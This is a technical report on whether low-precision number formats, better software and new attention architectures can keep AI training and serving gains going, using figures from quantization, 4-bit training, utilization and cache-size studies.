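The tradeoff between bits and parameters has held up, but the best number of bits has changed. *QuEST* (2025) introduced a training method that stayed stable even with 1-bit weights and activations. With this method, 4 bits worked best, slightly better than 3 and clearly better than anything higher. *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) found that a formula like Kumar's made significant errors at low precision. But it confirmed the concern about too much training text and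 extended it to models that use low precision throughout training.

Maskey, Eichenberg and colleagues (2026), in *1-Bit Wonder*, went further down. They used quantization-aware training, in which the program makes its predictions with rounded weights but applies the corrections to a precise copy, so the model learns to work despite the rounding. Instead of evenly spaced levels, they chose levels that fit how the weights were actually distributed. They fitted the effective-parameter formula to models with up to 3.9 billion parameters and obtained γ = 3.32. With that value, one gigabyte of memory provides the following:

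| Bits per weight, including scales | Parameters (billions) | Share that is effective | Effective parameters (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.50 | 99% | 0.50 |
| 4.25 | 1.88 | 72% | 1.36 |
| 2.25 | 3.56 | 49% | 1.75 |
| 1.25 | 6.40 | 31% | 2.01 |

Quantization also has diminishing returns, and most of the gain in memory came with the move to 4 bits. Going from 16 bits to 4.25 multiplies the effective parameters per gigabyte by 2.7. Going from 4.25 bits to 1.25, a further 3.4-fold compression, multiplies them by only 1.5. As the number of bits approaches zero, the formula approaches 2.4 billion effective parameters per gigabyte, less than five times the 16-bit figure.

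According to the formula, the lowest precision is still best, and a direct comparison supported this. Maskey and colleagues trained three models that use the same amount of memory, with 4 billion parameters at 16 bits, about 12 billion at 4 bits and about 31 billion at 1 bit. The 1-bit model did best on tests that require writing an answer. This revises the 2022 result but doesn't show that the earlier experiments were wrong, because those models had no chance to adapt to rounding during training.

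It is less clear whether the advantage would hold for a model trained on thousands of tokens per parameter, because the models used to fit the formula were trained on at most 63. *Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models* (2026) also warns that two models with the same total number of bits can differ significantly in reliability, so average accuracy may not be enough to decide which one to use.

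### Training in 4 bits

Quantization-aware training reduces the computing resources needed to run a model but not to train it, because the chip still does the multiplications during training in high precision. To make training more efficient as well, the chip has to do those multiplications in 4 bits. That is harder, because small errors can accumulate over trillions of tokens.

Nvidia trained a model with 12 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens in NVFP4 and compared it with an 8-bit version. It needed several safeguards, and training got worse when it removed any of them:

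- About 16% of the linear layers, which hold most of the weights, stayed in 16 bits. Most of these were near the end of the network. When Nvidia quantized every linear layer, training failed.
- Before calculating the changes to the weights, the program applied a random Hadamard transform. This adds and subtracts the numbers in a group so that an outlier spreads over all of them. For example, 8, 0, 0, 0 becomes 4, 4, 4, 4. The program transforms both sides of the multiplication, so the transforms cancel in the product.
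- The weights shared scales in square blocks of 16 by 16. The program reads the table of weights in one direction to make predictions and in the other to work out corrections, and square blocks give the same rounded weights both ways.
- The program rounded the corrections at random. A value 30% of the way from one level to the next went up 30% of the time. Ordinary rounding would turn many small corrections into zero every time, whereas random rounding is right on average.

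Attention also stayed in higher precision, and the program kept a 32-bit master copy of the weights. In "4-bit training", therefore, most of the large multiplications use 4 bits, but the whole training run does not fit into a quarter of the memory.

The 4-bit model's loss was less than 1% higher than the 8-bit model's for most of the run and slightly more than 1.5% higher at the end. The two models scored almost the same on MMLU-Pro, at 62.58% and 62.62%, but the 4-bit model scored lower on programming tests, at 56.7% against 59.5%. Nvidia suspects that the gap on programming tests is noise.

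Even a 1.5% gap in loss matters, because developers spend heavily on small reductions. In a separate test on a model with 8 billion parameters, loss ended 1.5% higher with NVFP4 than with 16-bit training, and 2.5% higher with MXFP4. MXFP4 needed 36% more text to match NVFP4. If closing the remaining 1.5% took extra text at the same rate, NVFP4 would need almost 60% more to match 16-bit training. On a GB200, where 4-bit arithmetic is twice as fast as 8-bit, the NVFP4 run would then be only about 1.25 times as fast as an equally accurate 8-bit run. This is a rough extrapolation, and Nvidia found that switching to higher precision near the end of training narrows the gap, but the rated speed clearly overstates the gain.

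The newest results are better. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 550 billion parameters, 55 billion of them active, which Nvidia trained on 20 trillion tokens in NVFP4. The training used about 11 times as much compute as Chinchilla's. Nvidia had already used the format for the smaller model in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026). At three points in the larger run, Nvidia copied the model and trained the copy in 16 bits on another 74 billion tokens. The 4-bit model's loss was on average less than 0.4% higher than the copies'. Training became unstable at one stage, but switching to 16 bits didn't fix it, so low precision was probably not the cause.

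The copies had spent most of their training in 4 bits, so a model trained in 16 bits from the start might have done somewhat better. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with Kumar's description of 4 bits as a severe handicap. The earlier experiments used simpler rounding and lacked most of these safeguards, and Kumar and colleagues had expected changes in model design to close much of the gap.

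Better methods are helping the rougher MXFP4 format too. In *Training an MoE LLM in MXFP4*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 20 billion parameters at AMD and addressed a problem called oscillation, in which tiny changes to a precise weight almost halfway between two levels make its rounded version jump back and forth. Every 200 steps, they reset each precise weight to its current rounded value if the rounded version had moved more than four times as far as the precise one. The final loss was 3.335, compared with 3.328 in 16 bits, and the extra training steps needed to reach a target loss fell from 20% to 5%.

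This run covered only about 2 billion tokens, and AMD simulated the 4-bit arithmetic, so it could not measure any speedup. Wang and colleagues also tried three other techniques that made individual multiplications more accurate, but none improved the trained model. This suggests that the easy corrections may already be in use.

### Models released with 4-bit weights

Several developers now release models with weights already stored in 4 bits, so users don't have to quantize them. OpenAI's gpt-oss models of August 2025 store their experts in MXFP4, and the larger one, with 117 billion parameters, fits on a single 80-gigabyte chip. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, released three months later, uses 4-bit integers for its experts.

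DeepSeek did the same with a much larger model. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Pro version has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active. After pretraining, DeepSeek used quantization-aware training to adapt the experts to MXFP4. Experts make up most of a mixture-of-experts model, so storing them in fewer bits achieves most of the possible memory savings while the more sensitive parts stay at higher precision. At MXFP4's 4.25 bits per parameter, 1.6 trillion parameters would take 850 gigabytes, a little over half of what they take at 8 bits.

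Storing weights in 4 bits did not make DeepSeek's arithmetic faster, because the weights are multiplied by 8-bit activations, and today's chips do that no faster than they multiply two 8-bit numbers. DeepSeek estimates that future chips could do this mixed multiplication a third more efficiently.

Software can also delay the benefit. Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026), in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, report that AMD's MI355X could not use the 4-bit weights on release day and had to run an 8-bit version. A few days later, AMD's engineers got the 4-bit experts working and made some other software changes, and the chip's performance made its second-largest improvement of the month.

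Some users compress these models again. *DeepInfer-Mac* (2026) describes cutting the 4-bit experts of a later DeepSeek model mostly to 2 or 3 bits so that the model can run on a laptop with 24 gigabytes of memory. Each block of 64 weights has a scale and an offset, which together add half a bit per weight. A "3-bit" expert therefore takes 3.5 bits per weight, and this overhead is a larger share of the total when the weights have fewer bits.

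### Ternary models

The most serious attempt to go below 4 bits is the ternary model, in which every weight is −1, 0 or +1. A choice among three values carries log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits. The chip needs almost no multiplication, because it only has to add each activation, subtract it or skip it. Microsoft's BitNet b1.58 popularized the idea in 2024. *Post-Training Ternarization of Qwen3-4B Capability, Effective Bit Budget, Storage Compression, and Deployment* (2026) points out that BitNet's low-bit weights are part of its training method, which is very different from converting a finished model.

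In practice, 1.58 bits per weight is hard to achieve. Maskey and colleagues count 1.83 bits when scales are included, and programs typically use 2 bits because unpacking anything tighter can be slow. But weights can in principle take fewer than 1.58 bits if some values are more common than others. In *TernaryLM* (2026), about 60% of the weights in the middle layers are zero, so a code with a shorter pattern for zero could store those layers' weights in about 1.37 bits each on average.

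*TernaryLM* also shows how much of the benefit can be lost on ordinary hardware. The model's weights took up one byte each, a quarter of the space of 32-bit weights, although ternary weights could in theory take up a twentieth. Generating a token took 9.41 milliseconds instead of 9.52, practically no improvement, because the program used standard multiplication software that doesn't take advantage of weights having only three possible values.

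Ternary models are also still fairly small. *Breaking the 1.58-bit Barrier for Ternary LLMs* (2026) cites a BitNet model with 2 billion parameters and Maple, a reasoning model released in 2026 with 20 billion parameters and 1 billion active. Maple shows that a model with ternary weights can reason. But DeepSeek-V4-Pro is 80 times larger than Maple, and the training problems that Nvidia found at 4 bits got worse as models grew and trained for longer.

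### How much is left to gain

Going from 16 bits to 4 reduces storage at most fourfold, or 3.6-fold with NVFP4, whose scales bring the total to 4.5 bits per number. Going from 4.5 bits to 1.58 with ternary weights would reduce storage by another factor of 2.8, or about 2.5 if those weights also need scales.

These factors are small compared with the increases in compute that scaling requires. Under the generous assumption that arithmetic became more efficient by the same factors and models lost no accuracy, the Chinchilla exponents imply that the fourfold gain from moving from 16 bits to 4 would remove 22% of the reducible loss. The further 2.8-fold gain from moving to ternary weights would remove 17% of what is left. The compute used to train frontier models has been growing about fivefold a year, so the first move is worth about ten months of growth and the second about eight.

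Dettmers makes the stronger claim in his essay that his work on k-bit laws identified the best data types and block sizes. Manufacturers have already adopted them, he writes, so any further change must trade memory against computational efficiency. He left quantization research in August 2024, partly because he thought it was reaching diminishing returns.

The 1-bit results fit this description well. A model with 31 billion parameters does almost eight times as much arithmetic per token as one with 4 billion, even if both use the same amount of memory. This hardly matters for a single user, but a company that serves hundreds of users in each batch would pay for nearly all of the extra arithmetic. Training the larger model on the same text would also take almost eight times as much compute. However, additions need much less circuitry than multiplications, so a chip built for ternary weights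 could make the extra parameters cheaper to run, though by how much is still unknown.

Dettmers's claim is less convincing as a forecast for the next year or two, because developers have not yet taken full advantage of the number formats that chips already support. When he wrote his essay in December 2025, the longest public 4-bit training run had produced a model with 12 billion parameters. Six months later, Nvidia published a 4-bit-trained model with 550 billion parameters and a smaller loss gap, while DeepSeek was still using 4 bits only after pretraining. A developer that now trains in 8 bits could at best double the speed of its large multiplications on a GB200, or triple it on a GB300, by switching to 4 bits.

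## Getting more of a chip's rated speed through software

Shorter numbers raise a chip's rated speed, but no program runs a chip at its full rating. Utilization is the share that useful work achieves:

utilization = 6 × active parameters × training tokens per second per chip / rated operations per second

The 6 comes from the rule of thumb for training, and becomes 2 when a finished model reads or writes text. The count includes only the arithmetic that the model requires, so it excludes calculations that a program repeats to save memory.

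DeepSeek's published figures for its V3 model allow an estimate of how much of its chips' rated speed training used. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey of reasoning models, lists 37 billion active parameters, 14.8 trillion training tokens and 2.788 million chip-hours on the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market with slower links between chips. Each chip therefore processed about 1,475 tokens a second. At six operations per active parameter for each token, that is 327 trillion operations a second, or 17% of the chip's 8-bit rating of 1,979 trillion.

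The rule of thumb leaves out the operations attention uses to compare tokens. Including these, *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) puts the total at about 250 billion operations per token instead of 222 billion, which raises the utilization to 19%.

### Fu's figures and the choice of rating

Fu's reply to Dettmers starts from similar figures. He puts utilization at about 20% in training, which Together AI says refers to runs such as those of DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4. He says it is often below 10% when a model serves users. He expects the next tenfold gain in performance to come from designing software and hardware together more closely and from innovations such as 4-bit training.

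His figure for training is right for both models. Nesov, a commenter on AI scaling, quotes Meta's statement that Llama 4 Behemoth ran at 390 trillion operations a second per chip, which is 20% of an H100's 8-bit rating. Meta reported 41% for its earlier Llama 3 405B, but it trained that model in 16 bits, where the chip's rating is half as high. *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025) adds results from Nvidia's test cluster.

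| Training run | Precision | Trillion operations a second per chip | Share of 16-bit rating | Share of 8-bit rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 405B, Meta | 16 bits | 405 | 41% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 8 bits | 327 | 33% | 17% |
| Llama 4 Behemoth, Meta | 8 bits | 390 | 39% | 20% |
| Llama 3 405B, Nvidia's test | 16 bits | 534 | 54% | 27% |
| Llama 3 405B, Nvidia's test | 8 bits | 851 | 86% | 43% |

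So switching to 8 bits doubled the rated speed of Meta's chips, but they did about as much arithmetic per second at "20%" as they had at "41%". In Nvidia's test, the 8-bit run was 1.6 times as fast as the 16-bit run on the same model, which suggests that 8-bit arithmetic can bring a substantial gain in practice. But Nvidia tested a dense model on about 2,300 chips, while Behemoth is a mixture of experts and ran on 32,000. Moving tokens between chips probably accounts for most of Behemoth's missing speed.

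For serving, *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) reports that each of DeepSeek's H800s generated 1,850 tokens a second, or processed 4,026 tokens of new prompts a second. At 2 × 37 billion operations per token, that is 7% of the chip's 8-bit rating for generation and 15% for prompt processing, so Fu's single-digit figure is accurate for generation. Both percentages leave out attention, which Zhao and colleagues note usually takes up most of the time when conversations are long, so the chips did more work than these figures suggest.

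Fu is also right that models lag behind the hardware. In August 2025, Patel and Nishball found that nobody had yet completed a large training run on Nvidia's GB200 racks, whose software was immature and whose copper links kept failing. At DeepSeek-V3's utilization, 100,000 GB300 chips could repeat its training in 11 hours, compared with 57 days on the 2,048 chips that DeepSeek used. But using more chips accounts for a factor of 49 in that 123-fold speedup, and faster 8-bit arithmetic for only 2.5. Most of the speedup would therefore come from buying more hardware, which is what Dettmers complains progress now depends on.

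### Where the time goes in training

In DeepSeek-V3, every token goes to eight of 256 experts, many of them on other servers. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) says that sending tokens back and forth took about as long as the computation. Doing one after the other would have left the arithmetic units idle about half the time.

DeepSeek's remedy, a schedule called DualPipe, overlaps communication with computation. While one batch of tokens is traveling, the chip computes on another, so communication adds almost no time. However, this requires 20 of the H800's 132 processor blocks to be used only for moving data.

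Chips also sit idle when a model's layers are divided among groups of chips that work in sequence. DeepSeek used 16 groups. The last group can't start until the first batch has passed through the other 15, and the first group waits at the end of each training step for the corrections to come back. With the usual schedule and 60 batches per step, each group would be idle for 15 of 75 turns, or 20% of the time. DualPipe feeds batches in from both ends of the sequence. By DeepSeek's formulas, this cuts the idle time by about two thirds if computing the corrections takes twice as long as making the predictions.

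Chips also lose time when matrices are small. GPT-3 represents each token as a list of 12,288 numbers, so splitting its layers across eight chips leaves each chip with slices 1,536 wide. Patel and Nishball found that splitting them across only four chips worked better, because wider slices allow more operations per byte. The problem is worse in a mixture of experts, because each expert receives only a small part of the batch.

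Better software has recovered a good deal of this lost speed. On 128 H100s training a GPT-3-sized model, improvements to Nvidia's software during 2024 raised utilization from 34% to 54% in 16-bit training and from 29.5% to 39.5% in 8-bit training. This cut the cost of 8-bit training from 72 to 54 cents per million tokens. The gains seem to tail off, however. For the small Llama 3 8B, speed improved only slightly between November 2024 and April 2025, almost two years after the H100 went into mass production.

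### FlashAttention

Some of the improvement comes from fused kernels, which do several steps in one program without sending intermediate results to off-chip memory. The best known is FlashAttention, which Dao, Fu and colleagues published in 2022. An ordinary attention program writes the table of match scores between all pairs of tokens to off-chip memory, then reads it back to turn the scores into weights. For 8,192 tokens, the table has 67 million entries and, at 16 bits each, takes up 134 megabytes. A layer typically has dozens of these tables.

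FlashAttention never stores the whole table. It works as follows:

1. Load a block of tokens into the small, fast memory on the chip.
2. Compute the match scores for that block only.
3. Add the block's weighted information to a running sum, and add its scores to a running total.
4. Discard the scores and load the next block.

Each weight depends on the total over all tokens, which the program doesn't have until it reaches the last block, so it rescales the running sum as it goes. The answer is the same as before, apart from rounding.

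Dao and colleagues used FlashAttention to train GPT-2 up to three times as fast, but they trained BERT only 15% faster than an already well-tuned program did. FlashAttention-2 (2023) roughly doubled the speed of the attention step and reached up to 73% of the A100's rated speed. It reached only 35% on the newer H100, partly because it didn't use that chip's ability to fetch data and multiply at the same time. FlashAttention-3 (2024) raised the H100 figure to 75%, and FlashAttention-4 (2026) reached 71% on the B200.

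The versions after FlashAttention-2 mostly recovered utilization that had fallen with each new chip. These gains recur with every generation of chips, but they only bring a chip closer to its rated speed, so counting both the faster chip and the better kernel in full counts part of the gain twice. Speeding up one kernel also has a limited effect on total training time. If attention takes a fifth of that time, making it twice as fast saves a tenth of the total.

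### Serving users faster

A chip's arithmetic units stay busy while it reads a prompt but mostly wait for memory while it writes a reply. If one chip does both, a long new prompt delays replies already under way. Many companies therefore separate the two jobs. DeepSeek reads prompts on groups of 32 chips and writes replies on larger groups, where each chip holds only a few experts and can collect a bigger batch for each. Shan and colleagues measured up to five times better performance with such a setup on a GB200 rack than on B200 servers. The rack also has faster links between more chips, so software accounts for only part of the improvement.

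Speculative decoding reduces the time a chip spends waiting for memory per token. A small program drafts the next token or several, and the large model checks all of them in one pass. Since the chip has to fetch the parameters anyway, checking two tokens takes hardly longer than writing one. DeepSeek-V3 uses an extra layer for drafting and accepted 85% to 90% of the second tokens, which made writing about 1.8 times as fast. But the method relies on arithmetic capacity that would otherwise sit idle, and large batches leave little of it. Shan and colleagues found that drafting then reduces performance, because the chip spends time on drafts that it could have spent on other users' requests.

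Operators also leave arithmetic capacity idle on purpose. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that benchmarks AI chips, explains in *InferenceX Articles* that quick replies require small batches, so a company that promises quick replies accepts low utilization.

### Why some of the idle capacity is out of reach

In the earlier example of a dense model with 70 billion parameters and conversations of 8,000 tokens, reading the key-value caches limited the number of operations per byte to 6% of what an H100 needs to reach its rated speed. Even perfect software would therefore reach only about 6% utilization, not counting attention. An operator at 1% could improve sixfold through software, but any further gain would require changing the model or the chip.

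For this reason, SemiAnalysis' *Model FLOPs utilization* recommends judging text generation by the share of memory bandwidth it uses. With the same model, a single user and 8-bit parameters, an H100's memory bandwidth limits generation to 48 tokens a second. A program that generates 40 uses 83% of the chip's bandwidth but only 0.3% of its arithmetic capacity. It does very badly on Fu's measure, although it could become only 1.2 times as fast.

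The links between chips can also limit speed. Zhao and colleagues calculated how fast DeepSeek-V3 could generate text if each chip held one expert and handled 32 tokens at a time. In every layer, each token's list of about 7,000 numbers travels to nine experts at one byte per number, and the results return at two bytes per number. The total is 3 × 32 × 9 × 7,000 bytes, or about 6 megabytes, which takes 121 microseconds over a link of 50 gigabytes a second. Overlapping two batches requires two such transfers per layer, or 14.8 milliseconds over 61 layers, so no user can get more than about 67 tokens a second. With the 900-gigabyte-a-second links of a GB200 rack, the same calculation gives about 1,200 tokens a second. The difference between these two theoretical maximums comes entirely from hardware.

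### Kernels written by AI

Low utilization persists partly because few people can write the fast kernels that every new combination of chip and model needs. According to SemiAnalysis, AMD's MI355X produced 20 tokens a second per chip with DeepSeek-V4-Pro on the day the model was released in April 2026, and 2,256 after 26 days and 31 sets of changes. Part of the gain came from switching the experts from 8-bit to 4-bit weights, but most came from replacing slow general-purpose code with fast kernels.

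Throughput could rise a hundredfold only because it started so low. For a model with 49 billion active parameters, 20 tokens a second uses about 0.04% of the chip's 8-bit rating, and 2,256 tokens a second still uses only about 4%.

If AI agents can do this work, new chips should reach their potential sooner. Fu said on The MAD Podcast in January 2026 that agents could already do it even for kernels, which he considers the hardest test of a programmer. He compares using them to managing interns, who need clear context and small, well-defined tasks. Fu is well informed, but his company sells fast kernels, and he wasn't reporting a measurement. A measured result from 2025 is more modest. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models repeatedly rewrite a program and keep the best versions, made one important kernel 23% faster, which shortened the training of Google's Gemini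 models by 1%.

Kernels suit such a system because a computer can time each attempt and compare its output with a slower program's. The comparison matters because a faulty kernel can still run. Nvidia's serving software had a kernel that worked only for lists of 4,096 numbers per token, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses 7,168. Shan and colleagues report that when this caused an error message, Nvidia's engineers deleted the check that produced it. The software then generated nonsense for more than a week without crashing.

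AI agents could bring kernels closer to a chip's rated speed faster than people do, and perhaps do so for unusual model designs that nobody would otherwise optimize. They can't exceed the rated speed, so a kernel that already runs at 71% of it can become at most 1.4 times as fast.

### The most that software could add

Raising utilization from 20% to 45% would make training 2.25 times as fast. That is ambitious but not absurd, as Nvidia reached 43% in 8 bits with a dense model. Full utilization is impossible, but even that would make training only five times as fast. With the Chinchilla exponents, 2.25 times the compute removes 13% of the reducible loss, and five times removes 25%. The compute for frontier training has been growing about fivefold a year, so a 2.25-fold gain equals about six months of that growth, and a fivefold gain about a year.

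Fu's tenfold gain therefore needs more than better software. One way to reach it is to multiply the 2.25 by 2.5 for replacing H100s with GB300s and by 2 for training in 4 bits, which gives about 11. But this assumes that utilization stays at 45% while the rated speed rises fivefold. That may not hold, because when Meta switched to 8 bits, the rated speed doubled but the actual speed stayed the same. A chip that does arithmetic faster still has to wait for data to travel over the same links.

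Dettmers thinks software has much less speed left to gain, at least for serving. He calls efficient large-scale serving "largely a solved engineering problem" that takes time and care but little creativity. In 2026, software alone raised the output of Nvidia's B200 from about 300,000 to nearly 500,000 tokens a second per megawatt in the six weeks after DeepSeek-V4-Pro came out, with each user still getting 50 tokens a second. Engineers did it mostly with known techniques, such as combining the experts' small multiplications into one large kernel and spreading the experts over more chips. So Dettmers seems right that the design is known, but implementing it takes weeks for every new model, and plenty of speed goes unused in the meantime.

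Fu has the better case on training. The 20% figure is accurate, Nvidia's tests show that chips can do about twice as well on a model that suits them better, and Dettmers's essay doesn't rebut the point. But a doubling is worth only months of growth at the present rate, which is too little to overturn a forecast about the end of scaling.

Dettmers also thinks better software could help smaller operators. Serving a model efficiently currently takes many chips and enough users to keep them busy, and he thinks the common open-source programs work poorly at smaller scales. He expects that with better programs, anybody could run a model of about 300 billion parameters as efficiently as OpenAI or Anthropic run their largest models. That would threaten the leading companies' advantage in infrastructure, but it wouldn't make their next training run cheaper.

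## Whether another architecture can beat the Transformer

Better software can bring a chip closer to its rated speed, but the model's design determines how much arithmetic and data movement a prediction needs. Most attempts to improve on the Transformer change attention, because the arithmetic and data movement it needs per token grow with the length of the text, while the other parts need the same amount for every token.

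### What attention costs

For every token, an attention layer computes three lists of numbers, which engineers call a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the current token's query with the key of each earlier token to get a score, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and sums the values by weight:

output = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ, with wⱼ proportional to e^(q · kⱼ)

Attention exponentiates each token's score, so a slightly higher score gives a token much more weight. This lets a layer pick out one token among thousands. The key-value cache holds the keys and values of earlier tokens.

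Suppose each list has d numbers and there are n earlier tokens. The scores take about 2nd operations and the weighted sum takes another 2nd, so attention takes 4nd operations for each new token. The rest of a classic layer consists of four d × d tables of parameters, which produce the queries, keys, values and output, and a feed-forward block with two tables of d × 4d. Together these have 12d² parameters and take 24d² operations. The two amounts are equal when

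4nd = 24d², or n = 6d.

If d is 8,192, that is about 49,000 tokens. The earlier figure of 64,000 tokens applies to newer layers, whose feed-forward blocks have a third table. At 4,000 tokens, attention adds about 8% to the rest of the arithmetic, so even a replacement that required no arithmetic would hardly reduce the total. At a million tokens, attention takes 20 times as much arithmetic as everything else.

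Memory often becomes a problem sooner. A model with the shape of Meta's Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, each of which stores keys and values for 8 heads. A head is a separate attention computation with its own shorter lists, here of 128 numbers. At 2 bytes per number, each token of text takes up

2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes,

where the first 2 stands for the key and the value. That is 0.33 megabytes per token, or 43 gigabytes for 131,072 tokens, a length that developers call 128K. At an H100's bandwidth, reading that cache takes 13 milliseconds for every token the model writes. The chip does only about 8 operations with each byte of it, though it needs almost 300 at 16 bits to reach its rated speed, and larger batches don't help.

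### Smaller records of earlier text

One remedy, which Llama 3 already uses, is to have several query heads share the same keys and values. Its 64 query heads share 8 sets, with eight heads to each set. Without this sharing, the cache would be eight times as large.

DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention (MLA) goes further by storing one short list of numbers per token, from which a layer can rebuild the keys and values of all its heads. Chen, Choudhari and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Kimi K3, The Manos, The Mythos, The Legendos* that this makes DeepSeek-V3's cache about 43 times smaller. During text generation, the program skips the rebuilding and compares queries directly with the short lists. This takes about four times as much arithmetic in attention, because each short list has 512 numbers, while each key or value in an ordinary head has 128.

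That trade is good when the arithmetic units would otherwise wait for memory, but bad for agents, which are AI programs that use tools. A tool can return thousands of tokens at once, and the model must compare them with an already long record, so arithmetic becomes the bottleneck.

Sparse attention reads only some of the earlier tokens. In DeepSeek's V3.2 models, a small component called the indexer gives every earlier token a rough score, and the main attention step reads only the 2,048 with the highest scores. The indexer has to scan the whole text, so the total work still grows with the square of the text's length, but each of the indexer's comparisons takes far less arithmetic than one in the main attention step.

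*DeepSeek-V4* merges tokens in the cache as well as selecting among them, using two kinds of layers that alternate. One kind merges every 4 tokens into a single cache entry and reads only the best entries. The other merges every 128 tokens into an entry and reads all the entries, about 7,800 for a million tokens. Both kinds also keep the most recent tokens unmerged, because nearby words usually matter most. At a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% of V3.2's operations per token and 10% of its cache, although V4-Pro has more active parameters.

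*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a third saving, in which groups of layers share the same cache entries and some layers also reuse an earlier layer's selection. DeepSeek also stores these entries in 4 bits, which alone nearly halves their size.

| Model | Cache per token (bytes) | Cache for a million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B shape, if heads shared nothing | 2,600,000 | 2.6 terabytes |
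| Llama 3 70B shape | 330,000 | 330 gigabytes |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | about 3,600 | 3.6 gigabytes |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 890 | 0.9 gigabytes |

The DeepSeek figures exclude a small, fixed-size cache for recent tokens. V4.1-Flash has 40 layers, half as many as Llama, but its cache per layer is still more than 180 times smaller.

At 8 bits each, the 70 billion parameters of the Llama-shaped model leave about 10 gigabytes free on an H100, enough for the caches of only three users with 8,000-token conversations. If the model could use caches as small as V4.1-Flash's, the same space would hold caches for about 1,400 such users. Cache size would then no longer prevent the chip from using large batches, so changing the model could put to use much of the idle capacity that software seemed unable to recover.

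The researcher Sebastian Raschka points out a drawback of the compression, which is that the model can use older text only in compressed form. It is hard to tell from DeepSeek's reports how much this reduces accuracy. The base version of V4.1-Flash does about as well as V4-Pro's with a third of the parameters, but DeepSeek trained it on 45 trillion tokens instead of 33 trillion and improved the data. An earlier test, in September 2025, was better controlled. DeepSeek made V3.2-Exp by training its existing V3.1 model further with sparse attention, then gave it the same later training as the original. Both models scored 85.0 on MMLU-Pro, and each did better than the other on some other tests. However, the sparse version had trained on almost a trillion more tokens, which may have hidden a small loss in accuracy.

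These savings can't continue for long at the same rate. V4.1-Flash needs only a quarter more arithmetic per token with a context of a million tokens than with one of 4,000, after adjusting for precision. Even if a new design handled the additional text without any arithmetic, it would save only a fifth of the total at a million tokens. Most of the remaining arithmetic comes from using the model's parameters.

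### A record of fixed size

Linear attention is a more radical change. It removes the exponential, so the weight of each earlier token is simply q · kⱼ. The sum can then be rearranged so that the query comes last. Instead of keeping every key and value, the layer adds them into a single table S, the state:

S_t = S_{t−1} + v_t k_tᵀ

output_t = S_t q_t

Here v_t k_tᵀ is a table of the products of each number in the value with each number in the key. In a head with lists of 128 numbers, S has 128 × 128, or 16,384, entries, however long the text is. An ordinary head stores 256 numbers per token, so its cache is larger than S once the text passes 64 tokens. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) gives the size of the state as d² + d, where d is the length of the lists and the extra d numbers are for rescaling the output. It also shows that linear attention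 is a form of recurrent neural network, the type of model that the Transformer replaced.

Entries in a small table interfere with each other. Suppose keys have two numbers, and the layer has stored v₁ under the key (1, 0) and v₂ under (0, 1). Looking up (1, 0) returns exactly v₁. If the layer then stores v₃ under (0.6, 0.8), the same lookup returns v₁ + 0.6v₃. Keys with 128 numbers leave room for 128 entries that don't interfere, but a long text has far more tokens.

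Newer designs therefore correct the table instead of only adding to it. DeltaNet uses the update

S_t = S_{t−1} − β_t (S_{t−1}k_t − v_t) k_tᵀ

S_{t−1}k_t is what the table returns for the new key, so the bracket is the error, and β_t sets how much of it to correct. If the key has length 1 and the table returns 5 where the new value is 3, simple addition would make it return 8, while the delta rule with β_t = 1 makes it return 3. Gated DeltaNet also multiplies the old table by a number slightly below 1 at each step, so that old entries fade. *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues at Moonshot AI, 2025) introduced Kimi Delta Attention, in which each of the 128 positions in the key has its own rate of fading.

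State-space models such as Mamba grew out of control theory, but they have become hard to tell apart from linear attention. In the same notation, Mamba-2's update is

S_t = α_t S_{t−1} + β_t v_t k_tᵀ

This is linear attention with fading but without the correction.

With any of these rules, each new token takes the same amount of work however long the text is. For each head of Kimi Delta Attention, Chen and colleagues count about 7d² operations and 8d² bytes moved per token. The byte count is 8d² because the chip both reads and writes the whole table, at 4 bytes per entry. With d = 128, that is 131,072 bytes. An ordinary head with its own 16-bit cache reads 512 bytes per earlier token, so linear attention moves less data once the text is longer than 256 tokens. It still does less than one operation per byte, so memory remains the bottleneck.

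In practice, the memory that linear attention uses isn't quite constant either. Companies save the caches of long prompts so that later requests with the same beginning can reuse them. An ordinary cache can be cut off at any token, but a state table mixes together everything up to one point, so the program has to save copies of the table as it reads the prompt. Chen and colleagues report that vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, saves a copy every 32,000 tokens and at the end of each prompt.

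### What the fixed record loses

*Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) proves that a model with a fixed-size state can't copy arbitrarily long texts. A state of b bits can distinguish at most 2^b texts. Copying random text of a given length requires the model to distinguish all possible texts of that length, so the state has to grow with the length. The paper also proves that a two-layer Transformer can copy texts whose length is exponential in the model's size.

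The counting argument sets only a loose limit on how much a model can store. A random token from a vocabulary of 131,072 carries 17 bits, so a single table with 16,384 entries of 32 bits could in principle store about 31,000 tokens, and a model has hundreds of tables. Trained models fail well before that limit, presumably because interference keeps them from using every bit. In the same study, a Transformer with 410 million parameters was better at finding numbers in a long phone book than a Mamba model with 2.8 billion.

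Exact copying matters for ordinary work. When Dettmers began working on coding agents in 2024, he found that small open models solved almost none of the bugs in SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems, largely because they miscopied function names. Matching each misspelled name to the nearest real one raised an 8-billion-parameter model's success rate from 0% to 7%. Small models evidently already have trouble copying, and an architecture that copies less reliably would make this worse.

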